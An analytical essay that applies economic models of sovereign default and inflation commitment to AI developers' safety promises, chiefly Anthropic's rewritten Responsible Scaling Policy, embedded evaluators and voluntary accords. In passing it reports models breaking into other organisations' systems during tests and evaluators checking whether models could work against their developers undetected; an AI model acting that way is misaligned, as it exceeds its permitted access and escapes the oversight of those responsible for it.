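Bulow and Rogoff thought creditors' powers in foreign courts were an important reason governments paid. Julian Schumacher, Christoph Trebesch and Henrik Enderlein tested this in *Sovereign Defaults in Court* (2021), using four decades of creditor lawsuits in the United States and Britain. Lawsuits were rare in the debt crises of the 1980s but had become common by the 2000s. Governments that were sued found it harder to borrow abroad, because creditors with a court judgment could try to seize the money raised by a new bond.

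This favours sanctions, with two reservations. First, creditors are more likely to sue after a large haircut or a hostile negotiation, and either could damage a government's reputation even if nobody sued. Second, a court that only prevents a country from borrowing imposes the same kind of loss as lenders who refuse to lend. Under Bulow and Rogoff's own argument, the country could avoid that loss by saving. The court order would support lending only if it also put the country's savings or trade at risk.

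After Argentina defaulted in 2001, its creditors tried to seize its assets abroad. In 2012 the hedge fund NML Capital persuaded a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine naval ship, but an international tribunal ordered its release within weeks. Creditors also failed to seize reserves that Argentina's central bank kept at the Bank for International Settlements in Switzerland, which has legal immunity. A defaulter could therefore hold safe assets abroad, as the first theorem requires. An American court order finally gave the creditors leverage by stopping Argentina from paying its other bondholders unless it paid NML too. Argentina defaulted again in 2014 and settled two years later. The order worked because Argentina had debts it wanted to keep paying, so it doesn't explain why a country would avoid defaulting on everything.

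In *The Costs of Sovereign Default* (2017), Benjamin Hébert and Jesse Schreger used the rulings in that case to estimate the damage from default. Each ruling changed the chance of a default for reasons that had little to do with news about Argentina's economy. When the chance rose by 10 percentage points, the value of Argentine companies fell by about 6 per cent. So investors expected default to harm firms that had not borrowed the money. The theory of general reputation predicts this, but default could also hurt companies because domestic banks hold government bonds, or because the court's restrictions might interfere with the companies' own dealings abroad.

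Trade should provide a clearer test. Creditor countries can restrict their own trade with a defaulter but usually can't stop others from trading with it, so punishment should reduce the defaulter's trade with creditors more than its trade with other countries. In *One Reason Countries Pay Their Debts* (2005), Andrew Rose found that trade between a debtor and its official creditors fell by about 8 per cent a year after a renegotiation and stayed low for around 15 years, which is consistent with punishment. But in *Is It Punishment?* (2011), José Vicente Martínez and Guido Sandleris found that defaulters' trade with creditor countries fell no more than their trade with other countries. The decline more likely came from a weaker economy or from exporters losing access to credit, which could happen either because their banks feared lawsuits or because they had stopped trusting the country.

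## Applying the conditions to AI developers' safety promises

Economists who study default can compare hundreds of cases over several centuries. The companies that build the most capable AI systems have made detailed safety promises only since 2023, so there are few precedents. But like a central bank's promises, these can become harder to keep when the time comes to act on them. A developer says it will hold back a model if the model proves dangerous and the safeguards aren't ready. By the time that happens, the company may have spent billions of dollars on the model, and a rival may be about to release its own.

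The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) argues for if-then commitments, which people can accept without agreeing on how near the danger is. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published fairly detailed versions by then. The economic models of inflation and debt are about governments, so applying their conditions to these companies is an inference not found in the original work.

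### A promise rewritten before it fell due

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures can't keep up (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic later called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable.

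Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." One recommendation is security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and it publishes a list of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments".

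Anthropic's main reason for the change is that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) adds that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet the highest security requirements alone. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report another argument, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

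Anthropic says it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while others moved ahead. It therefore rewrote the promise before having to keep it, much as a government might repeal an inflation target just before the target became hard to meet. But people had already relied on the promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to the mast like Ulysses, an image economists often use to explain commitment. He points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind them to the mast.

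The exceptions had also grown. According to Williams and Freund, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second allowed it to do so if a rival was about to cross one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. So the policy was never a commitment in the economists' sense. McCallum objected that a government can rewrite a central banker's contract, and this objection applies more strongly here because Anthropic writes the policy that is supposed to restrain it.

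### Telling a breach from a good reason

Lenders can excuse a default if they can see that the borrower had bad luck. Outsiders can partly check Anthropic's claim about its rivals, since other developers publish their safety policies too. Its claim about unclear thresholds is harder to check.

One threshold in the old policy was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to explain how it had made the risks acceptable. On 10 February 2026 the company said its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross this threshold. Anthropic (2026) admitted on its policy page that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks after the announcement, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. To its credit, Anthropic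 published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting for the model to cross the old threshold.

A company might have done all this because it had honestly found its threshold unworkable or because it wanted to escape an expensive duty. Suppose observers are 50 per cent sure that a developer is the committed type. If they think a committed developer would rewrite such a rule with probability 0.4 and an opportunist with probability 0.8, seeing the rewrite lowers their confidence to 33 per cent. If the first probability is 0.7 instead of 0.4, their confidence falls only to 47 per cent.

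This may be why well-informed people disagreed about version 3.0. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders considered it a broken commitment and that some now dismiss every developer's safety promises. Williams and Freund disliked the change but came to think that an honest account of constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. The two sides can disagree about how often a well-meaning company would do what Anthropic did, even if they agree about what it did.

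Much of the evidence about whether developers keep their promises comes from the developers themselves. In 2024 Anthropic listed several of its own lapses, including a set of tests finished three days late. That is to its credit, but admitting a small lapse does a company little harm, so it reveals little about whether the company would admit a large one. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company was almost three months early in meeting a goal for finding weaknesses in its own safeguards, but Anthropic itself set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result.

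In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight promises from 2023, using only behaviour the companies had disclosed publicly. This is a sensible way to compare companies from outside, but a company that keeps a promise without disclosing it looks much like one that breaks it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

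In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made the same promise. Both companies had recently disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

Evaluators can help the public tell a breach from an excusable change only if they can publish what they find. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI both still wanted strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions and that evaluators it had already worked with would control their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential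 information.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside the company for four months, looking for signs that models could work against their developers without getting caught. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

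Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they examine. An evaluator that fears losing a client is like a central bank auditor whom the governor can dismiss.

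Employees must also feel free to talk to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, as CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, other employees may now be more cautious about talking to evaluators.

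Even a fully independent evaluator has to rely on tests, and researchers in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explain that test results often fail to predict how a model will behave elsewhere. An evaluator can confirm much more reliably that a company ran its tests, secured its computers or waited the promised number of days. For example, Anthropic says it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models, and an insider could detect a breach from the company's records. Whether a company has broken a promise to keep catastrophic risk low is much more open to dispute.

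### What good conduct reveals

A developer's governance might commit it to its safety promises. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purpose includes more than profit, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to keep it to that purpose. Neither arrangement prevented the company from dropping its promise to pause. Two months later, the trust gained the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. A developer may also be committed because its leaders would rather lose money than break their word, but outsiders can't observe that directly.

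Outsiders can observe the sacrifices a developer makes for safety. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve safety and security, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to this work. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's view that the delay is substantial because often only a few months separate the leading American companies. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

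In Vickers's model, a tough policymaker proves himself by accepting a loss that an opportunist would refuse. It isn't clear that the delay was such a loss. Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), a gain of about $90 billion for a company worth around $1.3 trillion. If investors reward a company for being careful, an opportunist will be careful too. But the rise is weak evidence about the effect of the delay, because rumours of a major breakthrough at Anthropic had circulated over the weekend and the same announcement included proposals for regulation that would also slow rivals.

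In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This may make AI safer whatever the companies' motives. It also makes the practice weaker evidence of those motives, because a company that adopts it to attract recruits looks like one that believes in it, just as Barro's opportunist looks like a committed policymaker as long as imitating one benefits him.

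The record so far comes mostly from promises that were relatively easy to keep. Anthropic says it put its current protections in place at reasonable cost, but that the later ones might be impossible without collective action. It kept its promise on the current protections and withdrew its promise on the later ones. An opportunist would have done the same, and so might a committed developer that thought a pause would only help less careful rivals.

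### One gain against later losses

Suppose a developer gains 10 by breaking a promise once, then loses 2 in business and trust every year afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later losses have a present value of 18, more than the gain, so the developer keeps its promise. If there is also a 30 per cent chance each year that nothing after that year will matter to it commercially, the factor falls to 0.63 and the present value of the losses to 3.4, so the developer breaks its promise.

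AI developers may have unusual reason to expect such an end. Amodei and others worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. A developer that expects this to give it an unassailable lead may care little about whether people trust it afterwards. Its reputation would then stop restraining it just when it is most tempted to break its promises, as in the last year of the inflation game. But investors who value a company at $1.3 trillion presumably expect many years of profit. That gives its managers a reason to keep its safety promises, though a strong one only if breaking them would put much of that profit at risk.

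The harm from a breach may also be permanent. A country can recover from a few years of inflation, but nobody can recall model weights once thieves have copied them, and a sufficiently severe catastrophe would leave nobody to punish the developer. The developer would suffer in a catastrophe too, but it has less at stake than society does. For a company valued at $1.3 trillion, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $1.3 billion. The company may gain more than that by releasing a model, even though the expected harm to everyone else could be far larger.

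AI developers have rivals, which makes them harder to compare with governments. A central bank doesn't lose control of the economy to a less responsible central bank by keeping inflation at zero. But if Anthropic is right that pausing alone can let less responsible developers take the lead, a developer that cares only about safety might break its promise to pause. Breaking the promise would then reveal little about the developer's motives, unlike high inflation in Barro's model.

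One response is to make promises conditional on what others do. Anthropic has adopted some commitments that apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the same standards. Such promises are more credible because a developer can keep them without falling behind. But each company must be able to observe the others, which again requires evaluators they all trust. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which developers choose whether to sign a safety agreement. The agreements work in the model because other developers or an institution sanction those who sign and then cheat.

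### What a company would lose after a breach

In Bulow and Rogoff's model, a country that defaults loses little because it can still buy insurance from people who don't care about its past. By the same argument, an AI developer that breaks a safety promise would lose little if it could still find customers, investors and staff.

Most customers want a model that does their work well at a reasonable price. They can test that themselves, and a broken promise about future models doesn't make the present one worse. Investors care about the company's profits. Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic sold shares to the public and reached a value of $2 trillion on the first day of trading, 19 November, before falling back to about $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. If there was a financial penalty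 for dropping the promise, it was too small to stand out, though nobody knows what the company would have been worth otherwise.

Staff are harder to replace, because many joined because of the company's mission. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in 2026, some because they thought it was pushing the industry towards recursive self-improvement. One former employee, Jacob Coxon, spoke at a protest outside its offices on the day its shares began trading. Their complaints went beyond the old promise to pause, so we can't tell from their departures what effect dropping it had.

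Even the loss of many researchers might not deter a rich company from breaking a safety promise. Suppose a breach drove away a fifth of a developer's 1,000 researchers, and each replacement cost an extra $1 million a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the present value of that extra spending would be $2 billion, or about 0.15 per cent of the value of a $1.3 trillion company. The loss could be much greater if a few of those researchers knew things that no replacement could quickly learn.

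Cole and Kehoe's argument about general reputation offers more hope. A company that breaks a safety promise might also lose the trust of businesses that give it confidential data, or of governments that buy its services. These relationships continue for years, and a company can't replace them with savings. But the breach would damage them only if people believed a developer that breaks its safety promises is also likely to misuse data or break contracts. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments, but report no loss of customers or contracts.

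### Who would impose the punishment

In Barro and Gordon's model, workers punish the government just by protecting their own wages. An AI developer's customers have no such motive. A customer that gives up the best available AI model to protest a broken promise bears all the inconvenience, while everyone benefits from better safety. The free-rider problem that Rogoff dismissed for inflation therefore applies to AI safety promises. Safety researchers may resign out of conviction, but the company then loses some of the people most likely to insist on safeguards.

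Campaigners can coordinate criticism more easily than a boycott. Days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe developer. Two years earlier, in 2024, *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*, in the centre's AI Safety Newsletter, had warned that companies could violate voluntary policies without serious repercussions. Other developers might hire away a rival's unhappy staff, but Williams and Freund fear that they will instead use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

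The White House Accord on Super Intelligence could make coordination easier. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Each company promises internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the process. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord is not a law and establishes no common auditor or testing method. People can easily see whether a company has appointed an auditor and a committee but will find it much harder to agree on whether the controls work, so the accord gives them a common definition of only the most obvious breaches.

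The signatories call the accord "morally binding", though Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes them as saying that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. But developers can change the framework if they publish their reasons, so a company can still replace its current promise with a weaker one. Anthropic also keeps a separate document for its legal duties, so the law probably doesn't cover the more ambitious parts of its own policy.

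The European Union's AI Act allows larger penalties. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. That could outweigh the gain from avoiding a short delay, but the fine applies only to breaches of the Act, and abandoning a voluntary promise isn't necessarily a breach.

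Anthropic's stock market listing adds another possible sanction, since shareholders can sue a company that misleads them about something important. The risk of a lawsuit gives managers a reason to describe their safety practices accurately, but it may also lead their lawyers to replace firm promises with vague goals.

Amodei now wants stronger laws, with mandatory testing and regulators who could block a release or stop internal training if the risk was unacceptable. He also suggests that developers should have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. A committed developer worried about its rivals might well volunteer a short wait and ask for a law requiring everyone to wait longer, but an opportunist might ask for the same law if it expected the law to fail or to hurt its competitors more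 than itself.
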